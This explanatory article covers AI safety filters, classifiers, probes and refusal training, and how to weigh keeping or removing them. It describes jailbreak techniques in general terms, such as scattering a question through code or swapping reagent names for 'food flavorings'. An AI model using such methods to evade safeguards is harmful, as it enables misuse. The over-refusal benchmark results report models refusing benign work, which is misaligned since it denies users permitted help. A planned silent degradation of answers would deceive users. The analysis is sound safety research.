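# Keeping, simplifying or removing AI safety filters and refusal training

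## The filters and refusals around an AI model, and how they fail

A safety layer is any safeguard between a user's request to an AI model and the answer the user receives. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these layers to keep their products from helping with weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and other harms. Some layers are tendencies the model acquired in training. Others are separate programs that read the conversation and can stop it. All of them let some dangerous requests through and stop some harmless ones, so whoever runs a layer has to decide from time to time whether to keep, change or remove it.

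The decision matters more in 2026 because Anthropic now sells Claude Fable, a model with strong hacking and biology skills, to the general public behind unusually strict filters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these filters allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos.

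### The layers that a request passes

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is toxic for a 60-kilogram adult. The nurse needs the answer to treat a patient, and any clinical reference contains it. Someone who means to poison a relative could ask in the same words, so the wording doesn't reveal the asker's purpose. A request like this, whose answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, is called dual-use.

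Before the user's question, the model receives a system prompt, in which the developer or the company that built the app gives standing instructions in ordinary language. The prompt for a hospital's app might state that its users are clinicians, while a general chatbot's prompt probably would not. These instructions cannot block anything themselves. They work only as far as training has made the model follow them, and they usually make its answer fuller or more guarded. They can also change during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that the company's system can add instructions to the prompt when it detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware.

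The model's own refusal training applies to everything in the conversation, including the system prompt. Developers train the model on many requests with better and worse responses, adjusting its internal numbers until it tends to decline the dangerous requests. The result is ordinary text, such as an apology, a suggestion to call a poison centre, or an answer that leaves out the dose. Training can also teach responses other than refusal. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, so that Claude would discuss self-harm with care instead of declining to engage, which is directly relevant to questions about overdoses.

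A safety classifier, or filter, is a separate trained system that reads requests, answers or both, and blocks or reroutes those it scores as dangerous. It is usually much smaller than the model it protects. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of rules that allow help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising the most tightly controlled chemical-weapon agents. A developer can run several classifiers side by side, one for each kind of harm.

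A classifier on the request can act before the model starts to respond. It may check much more than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable cover files, stored memory, web search results and content from connected services. A toxicology handbook that the nurse attached could therefore trigger the filter even if the question alone would not. Triggering a classifier does not always block the answer. On the Claude.ai website, Anthropic runs a suicide and self-harm classifier that displays a banner with helplines, and a question about a toxic dose may well trigger that banner while the answer appears as normal.

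A second classifier can read the answer as the model writes it. This catches requests whose harm only becomes clear in the reply. In the nurse's case, the sensitive part would be the figure in milligrams. The system can stop an answer partway through, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells app developers to discard the incomplete text. But a filter that reads only the answer can miss harmful content. In Anthropic's tests, attackers got a model to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents, and the output looked harmless to such a filter. Anthropic's later classifiers therefore read both the request and the answer.

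Probes work from the model's intermediate calculations instead of the text. At every step a language model produces activations, long lists of numbers that feed the next step and that the system would otherwise throw away. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the research paper behind Anthropic's current design, describes a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. It was trained on "soft labels", the graded scores that a larger classifier had assigned to the same conversations, rather than on human judgments,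 so it could learn that classifier's systematic mistakes. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker controls the wording of a prompt more easily than the model's internal states. It also found that probes and ordinary classifiers catch partly different things. In its system, a probe that fires sends the nurse's exchange to a stronger classifier for a second judgment instead of refusing it.

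If that judgment goes against her, she may still get an answer through fallback, which means sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Fable's blocked biology requests went to Claude Opus 5 and its blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Under the arrangement Anthropic described for the earlier Fable 5 and 5.1, the nurse would see a notice of the switch, and the conversation would stay on the weaker model until she changed it back. For a question this simple, she would lose almost nothing. But fallback doesn't always prevent a refusal. The substitute has its own filters, and apps that connect to the model through Anthropic's programming interface get no fallback unless their makers set it up. Anthropic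 also warns that the user will receive the refusal if the substitute is overloaded. Some requests flagged on the Opus models themselves fall back too, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that others are blocked outright.

The remaining layer works after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instructs the model, after it replies, to assess the conversation. The model returns the kind of harm involved, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence reason. At a false positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Those percentages measure agreement with the other classifier, which may itself be wrong. The method blocks nothing, as Business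 Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes, and users do not see the assessments. Other tools summarise an account's activity over many conversations, since some misuse shows only in the aggregate. The company can then warn the account holder or close the account, though one question about paracetamol should lead to neither. The nurse does lose some privacy, because when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to require that all traffic on models of that class be kept for 30 days, partly for this kind of analysis.

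These layers are easy to confuse from the outside. According to Anthropic's billing guide, an app receives the same status code whether the model itself refuses or a classifier blocks the request, and only an accompanying category field identifies which classifier fired. If a filter is blocking the nurse's requests, retraining the model to refuse less will not unblock them.

### Misses, false refusals and the threshold

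A layer can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful request or answer that the layer lets through. A false refusal, or false positive, is a harmless request that the layer declines, blocks or reroutes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that are falsely refused. The nurse's question counts as a false refusal because it is rerouted, even when Opus 5 answers it well.

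Take a classifier that scores 100,000 requests in a day, 100 of them harmful. The counts are invented:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (100) | 90 | 10 (misses) |
| Harmless requests (99,900) | 999 (false refusals) | 98,901 |

The classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Because harmful requests are so rare, harmless ones make up 999 of the 1,089 blocked requests, or about eleven in twelve. A reviewer who looked only at blocked requests would think the filter hopeless, even though its error rates look rather good.

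The classifier gives each request a score, say between 0 and 1, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose the table describes a threshold of 0.5 and the developer lowers it to 0.3. The system still blocks everything it blocked before, and now also blocks requests that score between 0.3 and 0.5. A few of those are harmful but most are not, so misses might fall from 10 to 3 while false refusals rise from 999 to 5,000. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might reduce false refusals to 200 but increase misses to 25. Moving the threshold can never reduce both errors, because it doesn't change any request's score.

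A better classifier changes the scores. If retraining moves the nurse's question from 0.6 to 0.2, and a disguised request for a poison from 0.4 to 0.9, then a threshold of 0.5 gets both right instead of both wrong. On the invented traffic above, such a classifier might miss 5 harmful requests and stop 300 harmless ones.

Anthropic's published figures suggest that real systems can improve in this way. Its first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic reports that the successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real use and added about 1% to computing costs. Attackers made 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious vulnerability. All of this is the developer's own testing, and the two generations did not face the same attacks, so the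 evidence that the classifiers improved is stronger than the evidence for how much. It is cleaner to compare systems at the same refusal rate, because otherwise a stricter classifier can easily look like a better one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets each system's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then compares how many attacks get through.

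Some false refusals are deliberate. A developer may set a classifier to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, so the company blocks anything that does not look clearly safe and accepts that this will frustrate users. The nurse's question could easily fall within such a margin. The refusal would then result from a policy decision about how much caution to apply, and better training data alone would not fix it.

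The safety margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request within the margin, which was unlikely to do harm anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests. Attackers have, for instance, scattered the pieces of a harmful question through the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble and answer it. Such disguises can also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic found that under some of them, the model's score on a test of doctoral-level science fell from 74% to as low as 32%. Other disguises reduced performance less, so developers cannot rely on this effect to protect against jailbreaks.

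Stacking filters, which engineers call defence in depth, lets fewer harmful requests through but refuses more harmless ones. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, only 1% gets past both. If each also wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests, together they can refuse nearly 2%. When the same disguise defeats both filters, a common-cause failure, the second filter adds less protection, but a legitimate user, such as a nurse, still faces the extra refusals.

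### A boundary learned from examples

Some safeguards are not learned. For example, Anthropic detects known images of child sexual abuse by comparing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with a database of fingerprints from known images. Anyone with the database can determine exactly what this check will flag, and the same image will get the same result each time.

Nobody can do this for a classifier or for refusal training. Even where written rules exist, the classifier does not check requests against them. It applies a pattern it learned from examples generated from the rules, and that pattern is stored as numbers that no one can read as a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The written description settles little in the nurse's case. After Anthropic revised Fable's biology filter in August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) promised health professionals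 more help with clinical tasks, but also listed toxicology among the subjects that would still fall back. A clinical question about a toxic dose fits both categories. To find out what happens to it, someone has to send it, preferably in several wordings.

The same question may get a different response later. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI says he asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" shortly after its release and was downgraded to the weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal reply. Retraining can also change what a filter flags in ways nobody intended. When Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop one reported way around Fable's cybersecurity filter, the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The effects of changing a learned safety layer therefore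 need to be measured, including effects on requests the change wasn't meant to target.

### The choices

Someone responsible for a layer that stops the nurse can keep it, narrow it, merge it with another layer, replace it, or remove it for some or all users.

Keeping the layer is also a decision, and its drawbacks recur every day. Narrowing the layer means it blocks a smaller set of requests, either because the developer has raised the threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through, or because the developer has retrained the classifier to distinguish questions about patient care from weapons research. Merging replaces several systems with one, such as a single classifier that checks the request and answer together. This saves money and may remove duplicate false refusals, but it leaves fewer independent chances to catch an attack.

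Replacing a safeguard means using a different one or changing what happens when it triggers. For example, a system might use a fallback instead of refusing, or a company might review accounts later instead of blocking requests. Anthropic made such a change in June 2026. It had planned to degrade Fable's answers, without telling users, when requests seemed aimed at building competing models. Understanding AI reports that after a day of protest, Anthropic switched to rerouting those requests openly.

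Removing safeguards for some users usually means verified access, where the developer loosens them for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Mythos works this way, but organisations rather than individuals apply, so a nurse with a personal account would probably gain nothing. Removing safeguards for everyone would help her immediately, but it would also help the poisoner. How much it would help him depends on the layer's marginal protection, which is the harm it prevents that neither the other layers nor his own lack of means would have prevented. That protection is close to zero for the toxic dose of paracetamol, which he can look up in a library. It may be very large for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous, and the same biology filter may be blocking both.

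## Finding out what a safety layer prevents

One biology filter can stop both the nurse's question and a request for help with a pathogen, so a single figure for what it prevents would mean little. An assessor starts by naming one harm, one kind of actor and one route from the model's answer to the harm. For example, an assessor can test whether someone with no laboratory training could use the model's advice to grow a virus, whereas "biological misuse" is too broad to test. The result would be weak evidence about a trained virologist, who could use advice that a beginner couldn't carry out.

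The assessor then asks what this actor could get from other tools, such as search engines, textbooks, ordinary software and other AI models. After that come attack tests on the whole system with the layer on and off, repeated with each of the other layers off. What remains is an estimate of the layer's marginal protection. For one route over one year, it has roughly this form:

harm prevented = N × d × u

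N is the number of serious attempts, and d is the share of them that would get a usable answer without the layer but not with it. The uplift, u, is how much a usable answer raises an attempt's chance of success above what the actor's next best source would give. With invented values of 20 attempts a year, d = 0.8 and u = 0.01, the layer prevents 0.16 incidents a year, or about one every six years. If a free tool gives the same help, u is zero and the layer prevents no incidents, however many requests it blocks.

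Attack tests measure d, and most published evidence on safety layers concerns d. There is much less evidence on u, and N is usually a guess.

### Attack tests with the layer on and off

Switching off only the layer in question can give a misleading answer. Suppose a developer sends the same 1,000 attacks to a system with two filters (the counts are invented):

| Filters switched on | Successful attacks |
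|---|---|
| Request filter and answer filter | 20 |
| Answer filter only | 25 |
| Request filter only | 28 |
| Neither | 400 |

Removing the request filter alone lets 5 more attacks succeed, removing the answer filter alone lets 8 more succeed, and removing both lets 380 more succeed. The request filter therefore adds little while the answer filter works, but it stops 372 attacks when the answer filter is down, perhaps because of an outage or a botched retraining. The assessment should include both the 5 and the 372, because a developer who saw only the effect of removing each filter alone might judge both useless and remove them.

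Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of the company's first constitutional classifiers. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective known attacks and others designed to get around classifiers, and sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of what the model's own refusal training had let through. Refusal training alone stopped only 14%, but that figure understates its value because the prompts were all jailbreaks, many of them chosen because they beat models. Refusal training does better against people who simply ask.

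A fixed list of attacks also can't adapt to the defence the way human attackers can. Anthropic therefore offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could break an earlier prototype with a universal jailbreak. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and a single jailbreak had to produce detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

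That is good evidence that universal jailbreaks of the prototype were hard to find. But a participant who obtained nine of the ten answers was still counted as having failed, and a real attacker might need only one. The prototype also refused so many harmless requests, and used so much compute, that Anthropic considered it impractical. The bounty result therefore doesn't apply to the improved version, which produced the 4.4% figure.

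Entrants did defeat the system in a public demonstration in February 2025, in which Anthropic posed eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood their attempts for five days, but by the end of the week four entrants had answers to all eight questions, one of them through a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic counted 339 people who passed at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours in total. The entrants had two advantages over a real attacker. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal operation it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and fix the weakness.

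The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. In the most recent results, AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's 2026 launch, some within hours, according to OpenAI documentation reported by the security company Penligent. Half a year earlier, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had described a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, AISI's Xander Davies said the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours. He credited companies' targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers, rather than the greater ability of the newer models.

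Davies also reported that, on a single model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours and one for other harms about ten minutes. A developer who has measured d for biology therefore can't assume the same value for fraud. Hours of expert work also don't translate directly into protection. A jailbreak that takes seven hours may deter an amateur, but a professional can do it in a working day, and if the professional publishes the method, amateurs can use it without repeating the work.

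### Layers that fail together

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

Now suppose that half of each layer's misses are shared, because one disguise gets past all three. Of the 1,000 requests, 50 use that disguise and get through. Each layer also misses 50 of the other 950, about 5.3%. If those misses are independent, the three layers let through another 950 × 0.053³, or about 0.14 of a request. The total is just over 50, or 5%, which is fifty times as many as in the independent case, although each layer's error rate is unchanged.

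Common-cause failure also changes what happens when a developer removes a layer:

| | Three layers miss | Two layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.1% | 1% |
| Half of misses shared | 5.0% | 5.3% |

Removing the third layer lets through nine more requests in every thousand if the layers' misses are independent, but only between two and three more if the misses are shared. In the shared case, the third layer was adding little, and a fourth with the same weakness would add even less. A layer that fails on different attacks would help much more, even if its miss rate were above 10%.

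Layers with a common origin, such as a probe and the larger classifier that scored its training examples, are likely to share weaknesses. Two filters trained on examples from the same written rules may also both miss whatever the rules overlooked. To check for shared weaknesses, the developer can run each layer alone on the same attacks and list what it misses. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, only 0.1% would get past all three if their misses were independent. If 5% do, most of those attacks get through for a shared reason.

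Even the measured 5% is an average over the attacks in the test. An attacker who discovers the weakness that all three layers share will use it every time, and the layers will not stop him.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, two AI models went off the market because of a disagreement over what one jailbreak had added to the tools attackers already had. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past the model's cybersecurity filter. According to Anthropic, the bypass got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

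*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

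The government argued that the bypass gave users Mythos-level capabilities, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He also argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be called minor, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The order itself gave a broader reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

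In July, Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). None of these statements names a task that Fable 5 performed under the bypass but a weaker model could not. Amazon has disclosed even less, saying publicly only that governments often ask it about security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

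Anthropic's case is more specific, though it rests mainly on the company's own tests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had already written in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and previously known.

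Some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Her view deserves some weight, although Anthropic had shown her the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this is the company's summary of their opinion.

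If Anthropic's tests are right, this bypass gave attackers almost nothing they lacked, so u was close to zero for the tasks in the report. The tests don't show whether someone could have extended the method to tasks that only Mythos can do. Anthropic says that thousands of hours of testing before release found no universal jailbreak, which makes such an extension less likely but doesn't exclude it. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos. Officials therefore seem to have been judging what Mythos could do without the filter, while Anthropic was judging what the bypass got it to produce. Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrower question of what the reported bypass gave attackers.

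The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier, which by the company's figures blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false refusals in ordinary coding. On Anthropic's own evidence, the classifier may prevent very little. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the user may still get the answer unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. The classifier did help bring Fable 5 back, a commercial benefit separate from preventing attacks. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

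Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published after the relaunch uses four criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Weaker public models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
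| Breadth | For how many offensive tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | Already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy it is.

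Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If attackers had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw then, when no other tool could, the model would have scored high. The same model would score zero for finding it today, because every scanner now detects it.

This is the right question to ask about marginal protection, but under the zero rule the rating depends on which comparison tools are used, and the developer whose filter failed will usually be the first to choose them. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's bypass would probably be rated level 0. Officials who believed the bypass opened the way to Mythos would rate it much higher. The scale can settle such a dispute only if both sides run the same tasks on the same comparison models.

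Those comparison models have safeguards too, but their strength varies widely. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken, and the costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. An attacker who needs only the abilities of Gemini 3.1 Pro has no reason to try to get past Fable's filters. The filters therefore add little protection against that attacker, and they add a lot only for tasks that the poorly guarded models can't do.

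Developers can misuse the argument that a filter prevents little because the capability is available elsewhere. Suppose two equally capable models both have good filters. If one developer removes its filter, the capability becomes available to everyone. The other developer's filter then prevents almost nothing, and that developer can use the argument to justify removing it too. Developers who estimate a filter's marginal protection should therefore state what they assume about other companies' safeguards, and redo the estimate when those safeguards change.

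### From a blocked answer to a prevented harm

Developers can easily mistake the number of blocked answers in a filter's logs for the number of harms it prevented. Most people who send alarming requests don't intend to hurt anyone. Of those who do, many would fail anyway because they lack materials, skill or patience, and some will find the answer elsewhere. The logs can also understate a filter's effect, because people who expect to be caught may never send the request.

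Experiments with people come closer to measuring u. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the models gave beginners no advantage on this route, so a filter on those models would have prevented almost nothing.

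Too few people succeeded to support that conclusion strongly. With groups of about equal size, the percentages amount to roughly four people succeeding with AI and five without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from about 9 percentage points lower to 6 points higher, and the upper end would mean that AI nearly doubled the rate.

The trial is also weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are considerably more capable. By December 2025, UK AISI was reporting that models could be up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. A beginner may not be able to carry out good advice, so such scores can't replace a new trial, but they are a reason not to rely on the old one. Trained biologists might benefit where novices did not, since they already have the manual skills and may lack only a particular piece of knowledge.

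The uncertainty in u greatly affects the estimate. With 20 attempts a year and d = 0.8, the filter prevents nothing if u is zero and about one laboratory success a year if u is 0.06, the upper end of the trial's range. A person who has grown a virus would still need to take further steps to use it as a weapon.

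## Measuring false refusals

A filter's false refusals are easier to study than the attacks it prevents, because they happen every day and anyone with access to the model can provoke one. Researchers do this with test sets of prompts that a good system should answer. The results show which harmless requests a system refuses, but not how often real users make such requests. Developers can also count refusals in their live traffic, though a log entry for a blocked request doesn't record whether the block was a mistake.

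### Building a test set

Models refuse so few ordinary prompts that a random sample would reveal little, so researchers use harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten examples, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It also contains 200 dangerous prompts, written by changing as few words as possible, for example to "kill a person", because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2, run with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models were reacting to alarming words and ignoring the rest of the sentence.

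Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the work in *OR-Bench*. One language model wrote dangerous prompts and rewrote each into five that sounded alarming but were meant to be harmless. Three other models then voted on each rewrite, and those that a majority judged safe went into a set of 80,000. A harder subset of about 1,000 contains prompts that several leading models had refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more dangerous prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This suggests that developers' efforts to make models safer also increased false refusals.

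Newer test sets control the comparison more tightly. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) groups 141 biology prompts into 47 triples. The prompts in each triple set the same protein-design task and differ only in the target. In one triple, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline) or a bacterial toxin under US government controls (dual-use). If a model answers the benign prompt and refuses the dual-use one, the target must explain the difference.

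In real conversations, a model also sees earlier messages. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of single prompts, XSB, and a multi-turn set, MS-XSB, which has 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. In one scenario, a student of German asks for translations of alarming sentences, including a question about buying weapons on the dark web. Many prompts in MS-XSB are safe only within their scenario, so a model has to use the context to answer them correctly.

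### What recent tests found

Weidener and colleagues sent every prompt to 19 models five times, and three language models from other companies classified the answers. The overall rate of strict refusal, meaning that the model declined or deflected the task, ran from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. A separate set of 15 prompts openly asked for help with making something more harmful, to check that each model could refuse when it should. Seven of the models show the range:

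| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Openly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The overall refusal rate is a poor guide to how well a model tells dual-use prompts from benign ones. Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. Grok 4.20 has the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything, so its J is only 0.038.

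J also has a weakness, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. Those prompts are set in legitimate research, and a protein that binds a toxin could lead to an antidote. If J is calculated with the openly harmful prompts instead, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922. Whether Gemini is badly calibrated or nearly ideal therefore depends on whether a laboratory should get help binding a toxin, which can't be determined from the benchmark.

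The change between two versions of Claude is easier to judge. Across 703 matched trials, Opus 4.7 refused in 112 where Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered in one where Opus 4.6 had refused. The refusal rate for benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. Both versions already refused every dual-use and every openly harmful prompt, so this test detected almost no benefit from the added strictness. Opus 4.7 may have become harder to jailbreak, but Weidener and colleagues didn't test that.

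The results cover what a customer gets through the company's API, including any filters. Of 2,223 strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 2,218 had the same recorded reason, safety policy, which suggests that nearly all of them used one of a few standard messages. Many of these refusals probably came from a classifier rather than from the model's own training.

*BioTIER* (2026), another biology benchmark, found that most models rarely refuse its benign prompts, and that nearly all the exceptions are Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused mostly on topics close to dangerous work. RefusalBench consists almost entirely of protein design, so it may test the area where these filters are strictest. Its 76.6% figure is good evidence about protein design with Opus 4.7, but poor evidence about biology questions in general.

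Refusals can even prevent a model from doing a safety task. In *BioFirewall* (2026), models had to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the benign sequences and 82.8% of the toxins, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and 76.4%. The measured detection rate changes about tenfold depending on whether refusals count as detections or are excluded from the calculation.

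In the multi-turn test, Yuan and colleagues found that full compliance fell as conversations went on. DeepSeek-R1, the best of four models, fully answered 70% of prompts at first but only 56% over all 20 turns. Some of this decline may come from the test's design, because after the first turn the model received the new prompt and up to four of its own earlier answers, but not the scenario. A model may have good reason to refuse a question about buying weapons when little remains to show that the user wants a translation. The result suggests that context matters and can get lost, but it doesn't establish that compliance falls as much in long conversations in ordinary products, which usually keep the opening message.

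### Whether safety still comes with false refusals

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) appears to contradict OR-Bench's correlation. The audit collected over 7 million responses from 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It compared how often each model refused benign prompts with how often it produced harmful content in reply to toxic ones. If safer models still refused more benign prompts, the correlation would be strongly negative, but it was −0.032, practically zero.

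That figure depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's benign prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Leaving it out of the published OR-Bench figures gives a correlation of about −0.38, a weak trade-off that is very uncertain with so few models. The two studies also differ in how they score a harmless answer to a toxic prompt, such as a correction of its premise. Al Hasan and Biswas count it as a safe response, while OR-Bench counts it as a failure to refuse.

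In RefusalBench, which counts refusals of both benign and openly harmful prompts, models that refuse more of one still tend to refuse more of the other. The rank correlation across its 19 models is about 0.82. Much of that correlation arises because models that refuse almost nothing also make few false refusals. But among the eight models that refused at least 96% of the harmful prompts, refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 3.0% to 91.5%.

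So the correlation persists in at least one current test, but it describes the choices developers have made, not a trade-off that every developer must accept. *BioTIER* supports this reading. In a July 2026 retest of four leading models, three had shifted by 12 to 28 percentage points on the prompts they should refuse, while compliance with benign prompts had moved by about 2 points at most. None of this shows that models can be made to resist jailbreaks with as little effect on benign prompts. The harmful prompts in RefusalBench state their purpose openly, and a filter that must also catch disguised requests may have to block more harmless ones.

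### What distorts the scores

The easiest way to score a test is to search the answers for phrases such as "I cannot". Röttger and colleagues read GPT-4's answers and found full or partial refusals in 8.4%, while phrase matching flagged 13.2%. Phrase matching wrongly counted a helpful answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began by saying sorry for the loss.

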